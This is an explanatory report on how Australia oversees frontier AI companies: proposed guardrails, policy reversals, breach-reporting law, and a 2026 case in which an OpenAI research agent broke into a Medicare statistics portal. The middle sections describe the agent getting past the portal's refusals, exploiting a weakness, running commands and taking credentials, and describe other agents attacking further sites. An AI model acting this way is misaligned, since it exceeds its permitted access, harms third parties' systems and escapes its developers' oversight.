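# Oversight of frontier AI companies in Australia: guardrails, incident reporting and what regulators can find out

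## Frontier AI companies in Australia and the turn from voluntary to mandatory rules

Australia's federal government oversees frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable AI systems, through laws, agencies and voluntary arrangements. It uses these to find out what the companies are doing and, where it has the power, to hold them to rules. Almost all of the companies have their headquarters overseas. Their oversight became urgent in September 2026, when the government learned that in June an OpenAI agent had entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal. In November, ministers proposed mandatory safety duties and a new regulator. By then, Australian policy on frontier AI had already changed direction twice in under two years.

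### Models, agents and the companies that build them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model turns inputs, such as questions, into useful outputs. Most people use a model only through a system built around it. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' proposals paper that set out Australia's first plan for mandatory AI rules, gives the example of the ChatGPT app, a system that used the model GPT-4. Older, "narrow" AI did one job, such as recognising speech, while a general-purpose model can do many, including some its developer never planned for.

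Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier AI company is one that develops them. The term "frontier" is informal, and Australian law does not yet define it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the two frontier companies with the most visible plans for Australia.

An AI agent is a system that takes actions to reach a goal with little step-by-step direction. It can open web pages, fill in forms and run code, then choose its next step based on the results. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent's mistakes can affect someone else's computer before anyone has read its output.

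Things can go wrong at three stages. During training, the developer feeds the model data and then refines it, often by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. The model may develop abilities that nobody specified, and an agent that practises with internet access may reach systems outside the company. During internal testing, staff try to draw out dangerous behaviour before customers can, but they may miss it, or the agent may get past the barriers around the test. After deployment, the more familiar risks are misuse, unexpected uses and performance that drifts over time. The first two stages are harder for an outside authority to oversee because there is no customer to complain and no product on sale to inspect.

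### Foreign suppliers with local addresses

Australia depends heavily on imported AI. The federal parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit (2024) assumed in the terms of reference for its inquiry into public sector use of AI that most AI tools in the country came from overseas. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources likewise noted that most highly capable general-purpose models were developed abroad. AI is also widely used in Australia. The Australian Government (2026), responding to a Senate inquiry, put adoption among small and medium businesses at 40 per cent and ranked Australians high among the world's consumers of AI, though neither measure shows how much of that use runs on any one company's models.

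Frontier AI companies have been moving into Australia. In December 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with NEXTDC, an Australian data centre operator, for a campus at Eastern Creek in Western Sydney. According to W.Media's *OpenAI and NextDC unveil AUD 7bn plan for sovereign AI campus* (2025), the planned site has a capacity of 650 megawatts, and OpenAI would be an initial buyer of its computing power, with an option to buy more. Austrade, the government's trade agency, calls OpenAI an anchor customer in *Global AI leaders bet on Australia's success* and expects the campus to serve government, businesses and researchers with sensitive workloads. OpenAI also announced training partnerships with Commonwealth Bank, Coles and Wesfarmers, three of the country's largest employers, and has hired local lobbyists, according to Information Age's *OpenAI, NextDC ink 7b Australian data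 centre deal*.

Anthropic has opened a Sydney office and signed a memorandum of understanding with the federal government in 2026. In *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, industry minister Tim Ayres and assistant minister Andrew Charlton welcomed the company's commitment to align future Australian operations with the government's data centre expectations of 23 March 2026. W.Media's *Anthropic reportedly seeks up to 1.4GW of Australian data centre capacity* describes a tender for more than twice the planned capacity of the Eastern Creek site. The United States Studies Centre's *AI giant Anthropic wanted massive data centre capacity in NSW* summarises internal New South Wales government emails showing that Anthropic was interested in up to 5 gigawatts in that state alone, three times the size of Australia's entire data centre infrastructure. Neither these expressions of interest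 nor the memorandum means that the data centres will be built.

In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech of July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese argued that Australia can set the terms for AI because it has the land, energy and computing power that AI needs. This is a fair point about bargaining power, but those resources help much less with oversight. A developer can run finished models for local customers in a Sydney data centre while training and testing the next ones in another country, and a regulator can't tell from the data centre's electricity use what an agent did there.

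Many customers use a frontier model through an application programming interface, which sends each request to a model running remotely under the developer's control. A government department in Canberra that uses such a service sees only its requests and the model's responses. The developer holds all other information, including test results and logs of what its agents did. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources acknowledged that organisations deploying AI may lack the insight or resources to assess risks that arise in training and testing. Officials who are not customers know even less. They can wait for the company to tell them, read what it publishes, ask a foreign authority, or test the models they can access.

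Several public bodies share the work on the Australian side:

- The Department of Industry, Science and Resources drafted the 2024 guardrails and coordinated the government's 2026 response to the Senate.
- The Office of AI, in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, coordinates the design of the planned Australian AI Standards.
- The Australian AI Safety Institute tests frontier models and advises ministers and regulators, without powers of enforcement.
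- The Department of Home Affairs leads national security policy on AI.
- The eSafety Commissioner enforces the Online Safety Act 2021.
- The Attorney-General's Department handles reform of privacy and copyright law.
- The National AI Centre helps businesses and non-profit organisations adopt AI responsibly.

### The ten guardrails of September 2024

Until 2024 Australia relied on general law and on voluntary documents, the oldest of which was the 2019 AI Ethics Principles. In January 2024, after public consultation, the government reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm. The proposals paper followed in September. Consultation on it ran from 5 September to 4 October, and the government had published 275 submissions by mid-October, according to *Taking responsibility*, by the lawyers Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024).

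The department proposed ten mandatory guardrails, all of them preventive: developers and deployers would have to act before harm occurred. A developer is whoever designs, builds, trains or adapts a model, and a deployer is whoever uses or supplies an AI system to provide a product or service. For the developer of a general-purpose model the guardrails would have meant roughly this:

| Guardrail | What the developer would have had to do |
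|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish its governance process, with clear roles, staff training and a plan for complying with the rules |
| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, across all foreseeable uses by its clients |
| 3. Data and security | Obtain training data legally, disclose its sources and protect systems from unauthorised access |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test before release, including adversarial testing for dangerous capabilities, and keep monitoring afterwards |
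| 5. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand it, step in and reverse its decisions |
| 6. Informing users | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and make best efforts to keep AI-generated content detectable |
| 7. Challenge | Run a complaints process for people whom the system harms |
| 8. Supply chain | Explain the model's data, design, limits and risks to deployers |
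| 9. Records | Keep technical records, give them to authorities on request, and disclose certain large training runs to the government |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Demonstrate and certify that it meets the other guardrails |

The rules would have covered "high-risk" AI. Where a system's use was known or foreseeable, an organisation would decide whether it was high-risk by assessing the danger to people's rights, health, safety and legal position, to groups and to society at large, and then how severe and widespread the harm might be. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would count, but software that pre-fills a payroll form probably would not. The department proposed to treat all general-purpose models as high-risk, because nobody can foresee all their uses. That was broader than the European Union's AI Act, which places basic duties on all such models and keeps its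 heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The department also asked whether some models should face only a subset of the guardrails.

The ninth guardrail mattered most for a government trying to find out what a foreign company was doing. It covered any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities, meaning abilities that appear in training without anyone having designed them. Officials would therefore have heard about a model while it was still being developed. The rationale was that the computing power used to train a model helps predict how risky it will be.

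The eighth guardrail required deployers to report adverse incidents and significant failures to the developer, so that the developer could improve the model. A hospital, for example, would report that its diagnostic tool had started to fail. The requirement did not cover an agent that escapes its limits during the developer's own tests, because at that point there is no deployer and the developer already knows.

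The department did not settle on a legal form for the guardrails. Parliament could add them to existing laws sector by sector, pass a framework law that amended other laws, or enact a single AI Act for the whole economy. In November 2024 the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence recommended the third option. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) made thirteen recommendations, including a dedicated law for high-risk AI and a list of high-risk uses that expressly included general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The recommendations would also have required developers to disclose their use of copyrighted works in training data, and to license and pay for those works.

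### December 2025: the guardrails go on hold

No bill followed. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026), the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, opposed mandatory guardrails in an interim report in August 2025. It preferred to rely on existing laws, arguing that new ones could discourage innovation. *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, a news report by Johnson (2025), gives a milder account, in which the commission suggested a pause. Large technology companies had also objected, and Ed Husic, the minister who had promoted the guardrails, had lost the industry portfolio.

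On 2 December 2025 the government released its National AI Plan and stopped work on the guardrails. Ayres, the new minister, said existing law would be enough in the short term while the government decided on the guardrails' future. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that Australia's laws in areas such as consumer protection, privacy and online safety are mostly technology-neutral, meaning they apply to a harm whatever tool caused it. It also argues that regulators already know their own sectors, and that targeted changes can follow the technology more easily than one large statute. The government promised to intervene if more regulation proved necessary.

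This is a reasonable case for harms that surface inside a regulated industry, but a weak one for training and internal testing. A faulty AI medical device goes to the Therapeutic Goods Administration, whose staff understand medical devices. But the department had observed fifteen months earlier that Australia had few rules aimed at the upstream development of AI, and that its consultations had shown the regulatory system to be unfit for AI's distinct risks. The plan did not fill that gap with a duty on developers. Instead, the government assigned the study of upstream risks to a new AI Safety Institute, with A$29.8 million over four years. In April 2026, in its belated reply to the Senate committee, the government confirmed that the institute "will not be a regulator". The plan therefore gave frontier companies no new duty to provide information to Australia.

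The opposition Coalition welcomed the absence of an AI Act but called the plan a gift to the unions, while the Greens thought business had written it.

### July 2026: mandatory again, for other things

Seven months later, the government reversed its position. At the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI, in a single framework that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". Legislation was to reach Parliament early in 2027. He set up the Office of AI the same day to coordinate the design of the standards, and said he would seek the agreement of state and territory leaders in August.

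White & Case read the speech as a reversal of policy. It did reverse the policy's legal force, but it also changed the subject. Most of the detail in the speech and the accompanying release, *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton), concerns large data centres. They would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full grid connection costs, put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, and use less water. On training, the commitment was that no company should use Australian books, music, art or journalism without the artist's control, including control over the price. Albanese did not explain how that would bind a company that trains its models abroad.

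Albanese's announcement left out the duties proposed in 2024 that would have given officials information about frontier AI development. He did not mention adversarial testing or the disclosure of training runs, and he said the government did not aim to legislate for every possible risk because Australia could lose investment if it did. The release lists "safety" with energy and water among the requirements companies would have to meet, but does not describe the safety requirement. Albanese also did not say who the standards would apply to. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Clayton Utz, says they would probably apply to at least AI companies and data centre developers.

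Five consumer safety priorities followed on 20 July, all of them still plans. The most relevant to frontier companies was a digital duty of care. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) says this would require AI companies to build in safety from the design stage and deal with potential harms before they occur. The other four covered privacy, workplace safety, automated decisions by federal agencies, and a review of consumer law in light of retail surveillance pricing and purchases made by AI agents.

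On 20 August, both Houses of Parliament set up their own inquiry, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with members from government and opposition. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* claims the idea was the Coalition's. Eight months earlier, the Coalition had welcomed the absence of an AI Act. The committee was to examine whether existing laws were adequate, along with national security, data sovereignty, copyright and many other topics, and to report by 30 November. Webb and colleagues expected it to ask whether higher-risk uses needed mandatory guardrails after all, although they wrote that the government had ruled out a single economy-wide framework for regulating AI.

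An inquiry does not by itself place any duty on developers. Parliament also set the terms of reference without knowing that the OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal in June, which the government did not learn until September.

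## The 2026 Medicare portal incident and how the government learned of it

In June 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI was searching for Australian health statistics when it broke into a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI noticed in August and emailed the agency in September. Two weeks later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach from New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. Ministers described the damage as minor. They objected more to the fact that they learned of the breach only when OpenAI chose to tell them, in a message to a public inbox.

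### The task and the intrusion

OpenAI had given an experimental model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It sets its models many such questions to make them better at finding and interpreting published statistics. The model was for internal use only and ran without the full set of safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI described the case on 28 September in its statement *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length.

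The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the national health statistics agency, and failed. It then turned to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website popular with researchers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates this to between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Its timeline is drawn from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

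The portal refused some of the agent's requests. The agent then found a weakness that gave it access to the server behind the public pages, where it ran commands, read internal files and source code, retrieved aggregate statistics and wrote files. Nobody had asked it to do any of this. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) quotes Marles, the deputy prime minister, comparing it to climbing a fence, and not a particularly high one. OpenAI says the agent was looking for the spending figures the whole time. If so, this was misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that the developer neither intended nor permitted, with no human attacker behind it.

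Reports differ on whether the agent was in training or in an evaluation, a form of internal testing. OpenAI's spokesperson first called it an "internal evaluation", and Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, also places it in evaluation. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) places it in training. OpenAI's later statement refers to "internal training and evaluation" without saying which the Medicare run belonged to. The company used the same kind of research question for both, so the reports may all describe the same activity. Both stages come before release, so the difference matters little for oversight unless a law covers only one of them.

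### How many government sites

Press counts range from two hacks to five websites, partly because the number grew and partly because reporters counted different things. On 24 September Albanese confirmed the Medicare breach and named three more sites that the agent might have interacted with. OpenAI's statement four days later covered the same four. On 2 October the company disclosed a fifth, belonging to the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service. This is what OpenAI has reported about each:

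| Site | What OpenAI's models did | Did they reach non-public material? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Statistics Reporting Service (federal) | Ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files | Yes |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (federal) | Retrieved aggregate statistics; tried to get past access controls and failed | Apparently not |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Queried a public crime-mapping tool, which returned settings and operational logs as well as data | Settings and logs, but no individuals' crime records |
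| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics | Unclear; it depends on the agency's access policies |
| NSW National Parks and Wildlife Service | Gathered summary fire statistics in a way that went beyond the service's intended use | Yes |

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) counts "at least five" sites. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* calls the fire statistics case the second hack, which is also defensible if only Medicare and the parks service count as hacks. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news summary from November, gives a figure of three, which fits neither way of counting.

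Marles was too quick to dismiss concerns about the other sites. When the government announced the breach, he said that the agents' interactions with those sites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had tried to bypass the Institute of Health and Welfare's controls. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* cites an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report that hundreds of agents had spent almost a week trying different tactics there. The attempts failed, but they were not normal use of a statistics website.

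### What rests on OpenAI's own review

The government has some evidence of its own. Services Australia's cybersecurity staff confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, helped with a forensic investigation. But Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. The information about the agent's task, the reason for its actions and the date of discovery all comes from OpenAI.

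OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and the portal held aggregate data with no individual records. The portal's contents are stronger evidence than the review because they don't depend on how thoroughly OpenAI searched its logs, but they rule out access only through the portal itself. Of the wider network, Albanese said only that the evidence available at the time showed no broader compromise.

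OpenAI's account has changed on one point. In the email of 10 September, its security team wrote that the review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys to a system. Eighteen days later, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, presumably because it had learned more. The change gives some support to OpenAI's argument for investigating before telling anyone, but it is also a reason to treat the company's other "no evidence" findings as provisional.

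The public can't check most of this. The government has published the recommendations of the Rapid Review, which it ordered across agencies after the incident, but not the full report. Albanese suggested the report was withheld for national security reasons, according to Information Age. The Australian Federal Police, which had received no formal report of a crime, did not open a criminal investigation.

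### Eighty-four days, in two parts

Most of the dates below come from the tabled documents. KBIA's report puts the intrusion in July, which they contradict.

| Date in eastern Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| July | Hugging Face, a US company, detects a break-in by OpenAI agents; OpenAI starts reviewing its earlier runs |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the Medicare incident |
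| Early September | Marles meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and tells the Signals Directorate |
| 17 September | Gallagher learns of the breach |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator |
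| 22 September | OpenAI briefs officials on the technical details |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes its apology |
| 2 October | OpenAI discloses the fire statistics case |
| 6 October | OpenAI and Anthropic appear before the Joint Select Committee |

The government's complaint was that 84 days passed between the intrusion and the notice. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, as do Cybernews. That makes 54 days from the event to its discovery and 30 from discovery to notice. (The usual total runs from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. On a single clock it comes to 83 days.)

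OpenAI controlled the 30 days between discovering the incident and notifying Services Australia. It attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A reporting duty could shorten only this part of the delay, because a company can't report what it doesn't know about. If Australian law had required notice on the day of discovery, Services Australia would still have heard 54 days after the agent got in.

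Those 54 days passed because neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the intrusion as it happened, even though it was on the agency's own server, a legacy system. OpenAI found it only by reviewing what it described as billions of agent runs, a review it began because another victim, Hugging Face, had caught its agents in July. In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Albanese asked the investigation to find out why government systems had missed it.

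The fire statistics case shows that an incident can go unreported for months even when the company reports it soon after discovery. OpenAI became aware of the access on 29 September, reviewed it for 48 hours and told the authorities on 1 October. The wait between discovery and notice was two days, down from 30 in the earlier case. OpenAI's public apology was a day old when the case surfaced, so it had strong reason to act quickly. But the New South Wales government believes the access took place in June, which means at least 91 days passed before OpenAI noticed, over a month longer than in the earlier case.

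OpenAI says it has now dealt with the first part as well. It has blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and, by its own assessment, its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff for urgent review. In early October, OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised processors and spending more than US$500,000 a day to search some 50 petabytes of data on past activity, and it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world.

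A reporting duty might still speed up discovery indirectly. The Hugging Face breach prompted both OpenAI and Anthropic to search their records, and a rule that made more incidents public could prompt more searches. That would help later victims, or victims of other companies' agents, but not the first organisation that an agent enters unnoticed.

Another two weeks passed between the email and Albanese's announcement, and the company was not responsible for most of that time. Services Australia's staff checked the inbox once a day, and Gallagher admitted that the agency could handle it better, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI had made the message easy to underrate by presenting it as notice of a "security vulnerability", which that inbox routinely received, but it had also offered to brief the agency's security team. The agency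 first contacted the company for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. By then, government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready.

On 16 September, within that fortnight, OpenAI released a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its agents, along with six cases. The Medicare breach was not among them. Tom's Hardware suggests it was left out because of the framework's "Slow Track", which for security reasons delays publication of incidents that affect third parties. A government official who read the company's announcements that week would not have learned of the breach from them.

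### Who found the other incidents of 2026

Hugging Face, whose site AI developers use to store and share code, detected the July break-in itself. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic discovered that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during testing. It disclosed this on 30 July, after evaluations that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that Google's Gemini also broke into several systems. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, dates these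 breaches to May and says they affected three companies. Neither report says who found them or when the companies learned of them. Outsiders also uncovered some attempted break-ins. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that OpenAI agents had tried in late May to get into a University of New Mexico digital library and Data USA, a site that presents federal statistics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*. OpenAI said it had already contacted both. Discovery was quickest at Hugging Face, where the victim could see the attack. In the Medicare and Anthropic cases, the developer had to search its own records, which took months.

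### What the companies told the committee

Altman declined to appear before the Joint Select Committee in Sydney on 6 October, so OpenAI sent Kwon, who began with an apology. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts before speaking to the people affected. He said it had since learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that it should contact several parts of government at once. He promised immediate notice and regular updates in future. He also said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025 and had found no Australian cases beyond those already public.

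Kwon's explanation accounts for only part of the delay. Early findings can be wrong, as the change over the credentials shows. But the email OpenAI eventually sent was only a partial account, with five paragraphs and an offer of further evidence. The company could probably have sent something very similar in August.

Altman had met Marles in early September, about a week before the email, and Marles later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. OpenAI's security team had known about it for roughly three weeks, but Kwon told the committee that Altman had not known, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Marles had no notice from OpenAI either, so on this account neither man knew of the breach when they met. The claim about Altman rests on Kwon's word. If it is true, Altman did not hide the breach from Marles, but OpenAI's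 staff had failed to tell their chief executive about an intrusion into a foreign government's system. Kwon conceded that the way people inside the company became aware of it "could have been much better".

David Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. It had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts since the Hugging Face attack, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. Orr said Anthropic would have reported such a breach within days, if not sooner. Like OpenAI's findings, Anthropic's came from searching its own records. Orr's assurance also covered only the time between discovering a breach and reporting it, and Anthropic's breaches of three other organisations show that it, too, can take months to discover what its models have done.

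David Masters, who leads Anthropic's policy work in Australia and New Zealand, said the company was open to a law requiring disclosure, and Kwon said OpenAI would support one. Both companies acknowledged that telling the authorities was currently voluntary. Kwon said OpenAI had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply" as it learned of the Australian breaches, and he thought the law could supply one.

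## What existing Australian law already makes companies report

Australian law already makes many organisations report breaches of their computer systems, in some cases within 12 hours. No such law appears to have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the Medicare portal. The main reporting duties fall on the organisation whose systems an attacker enters, and in June it was OpenAI's system that entered the portal.

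This design suits ordinary cybercrime. Criminals would ignore a duty to report their own break-ins, so the law relies on victims, who have good reason to want help. When an AI agent breaks in, the developer is better placed to report because it has a security team, lawyers and logs of what the agent did. The victim may have noticed nothing, as happened at Services Australia. Computer offences apply to intruders, but they punish the break-in and don't require anyone to disclose it.

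### Personal information: the Notifiable Data Breaches scheme

The broadest reporting duty comes from the Privacy Act and has applied since February 2018. According to *Notifiable Data Breach (NDB) Scheme*, guidance from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), it covers federal agencies, businesses and non-profits with an annual turnover above A$3 million, and some smaller organisations, such as private health providers. An organisation must notify the Commissioner and the people at risk if someone gains unauthorised access to personal information it holds, this is likely to seriously harm at least one person, and the organisation has not managed to prevent that harm. Losing the information or disclosing it by accident can also require notification.

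An organisation that only suspects such a breach has 30 calendar days to assess it, according to OAIC's *Quick reference guide for responding to data breaches*. The 30 days start the day after the organisation becomes aware of the grounds for suspicion. Penalties for a corporation can reach A$50 million, according to *Notifiable Data Breaches in Australia*, a guide from the IT services firm Think Pickle. Manegy, a business website, describes a case in which the penalties covered weak security, late assessment and late notification as separate failures.

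The scheme extends to overseas organisations that carry on business in Australia, so OpenAI's foreign headquarters don't exempt it. If hackers stole Australian users' conversations from OpenAI, the company might well have to report the theft. An Australian business that has passed its customers' records to an AI company abroad generally remains responsible for assessing any breach there and notifying people. In practice, it would depend on the AI company to tell it about the breach.

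The Medicare incident falls outside the scheme because the portal held aggregate statistics, and the scheme protects personal information. On the known facts, neither Services Australia nor OpenAI had anything to report under it. If the portal had contained patient records, Services Australia would have had the duty to report, because the scheme applies to whoever "holds" the information, meaning whoever possesses or controls the record. If the agent had copied those records to OpenAI's servers, OpenAI might have held the copy, but it would probably have had to report only if someone then broke into that copy. Three of the five sites in OpenAI's disclosures belong to state agencies, which the federal scheme generally doesn't cover.

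Extending the scheme to intruders, with the same deadline, would have done little to shorten the delay. OpenAI gave notice 30 days after discovery, and the scheme allows about that long for assessment alone.

### Critical infrastructure

The Australian Parliament's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2018) sets much shorter deadlines. In the version in force on 4 June 2026, two weeks before the intrusion, the duty falls on the "responsible entity" for a critical infrastructure asset, broadly the organisation that owns or runs it. The Act covers assets in eleven sectors, including energy, transport, banking and health care. Where the reporting rules apply to an asset, the responsible entity must report:

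- within 12 hours of learning of a cyber incident that has materially disrupted essential goods or services
- within 72 hours of learning of any other incident that has affected, or is likely to affect, the asset's availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality

The 72-hour duty also covers "imminent" incidents, so it can catch some near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did no harm. Reports go to the Australian Signals Directorate unless the rules name another body. The Act lists a penalty of 50 penalty units, a standard measure for fines in federal law, for a missed report. A unit is worth A$330 according to MinterEllison's *Mandatory ransomware payment reporting obligations in force*, so the listed penalty is A$16,500.

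The Medicare portal probably fell outside the Act, which excludes assets owned by the federal government and by most bodies set up under federal law, unless the minister declares an asset critical or the rules name it. The minister can do this privately, so the public may never learn whether a declaration covers the portal, though a statistics website would be an unlikely choice. The exclusion doesn't extend to state agencies, but a crime-mapping tool and a set of fire statistics have little in common with the hospitals, ports and power systems on the Act's list.

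If the Act had covered the portal, Services Australia would still have been the one required to report, and only after it became aware of the incident. Staff read OpenAI's email on the afternoon of 11 September and told the Signals Directorate on 15 September, the day they confirmed the vulnerability. That would have been a day late if the 72 hours ran from when staff read the email, but on time if they ran from the confirmation. If OpenAI had faced the same deadline, starting when it discovered the breach, it would have had to report by mid-August, almost four weeks before the email.

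OpenAI may have been able to report voluntarily to the Australian Signals Directorate, which also accepts reports of incidents below the legal threshold. The directorate offers limited-use protection, which restricts how authorities can use the information against whoever supplied it. OpenAI instead wrote to Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs.

A frontier company could come under this Act by running a data centre in Australia, since critical data storage and processing is one of the eleven sectors. It would then have to report attacks on the data centre. If one of its models attacked another party's server, that party would still be responsible for reporting the attack.

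In October, after the Medicare breach became public, assistant foreign minister Matt Thistlethwaite pointed to the infrastructure reporting rules while discussing AI-driven cyberattacks, according to CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*. The rules help the government learn of attacks on a power company or hospital, but only if the operator notices them.

### Ransomware payments

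Ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. Australia's *Cyber Security Act 2024* requires businesses to report the ransoms they pay. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Mandatory ransomware and cyber extortion payment reporting is active*, the duty began on 30 May 2025 and applies to businesses with turnover above A$3 million. Some operators of critical infrastructure must also report.

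The duty requires a business affected by a cyber incident to report to the Signals Directorate within 72 hours of paying the extorter or learning that someone has paid on its behalf. Payments of any size count, as do benefits such as services or data. The penalty for not reporting is up to 60 penalty units, or A$19,800, according to MinterEllison. The government spent the first months educating businesses and moved to active enforcement in January 2026, according to *Ransomware payment reporting is now in enforcement mode* (Briggs, 2026), a post on an IT company's website.

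This law did not require a report in the Medicare case, because nobody demanded money and nobody paid. Services Australia would have been exempt anyway, since federal and state bodies fall outside the definition of a reporting business, as Clayton Utz's *Navigating Australia's first standalone Cyber Security Act 2024 (Cth)* explains. Even a private company doesn't have to report a serious attack under this law if it refuses to pay.

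Under the ransomware rule, a business must report both what it knows and what it could find out "by reasonable search or enquiry". The same requirement would be useful in a law on AI incidents. In the Medicare case, for example, most of the important facts were in OpenAI's logs.

The same Act provides for a Cyber Incident Review Board, whose chair can request information for a review and require certain organisations to produce documents. Those powers might help the government understand an incident it already knows about, but they don't uncover hidden ones.

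### The Digital Duty of Care

On 25 November 2026, two months after the Medicare breach became public, Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care, which places duties on the company whose service creates a risk. It amends the Online Safety Act 2021 and applies to social media, games, apps and AI chatbots. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* summarises the central duty as taking reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm from content, conduct and platform features. The Senate passed the bill 36 to 23 with the Greens' support. The Coalition voted against it, and the US government objected.

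The eSafety Commissioner will enforce the law, which, according to Goel (2026), in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*, requires companies to:

- submit a risk assessment to the regulator at least once a year
- notify the regulator before making significant changes that could create new risks of harm

For a frontier company that offers a chatbot to Australians, these appear to be the closest current law comes to a standing duty to tell an Australian authority about its product. Until now, the regulator has mostly had to ask for information through notices under the existing Act.

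The law also has rules for children. In October the House of Representatives accepted an amendment aimed at chatbot material that simulates emotional intimacy and encourages a child to depend on the chatbot in place of human relationships. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting, notes that the amendment is narrower than a ban on all emotional intimacy because the material must do both.

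The maximum penalty is 5 per cent of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater, so the percentage applies only to companies with turnover above about A$2.2 billion. The percentage came from the Greens, whose support the government needed in the Senate, according to an Associated Press report carried by the US broadcaster WFTV. People will also be able to sue companies directly for breaching the duty. Previously, Australians could only complain through the eSafety Commissioner, who lacked resources and enforcement powers, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*.

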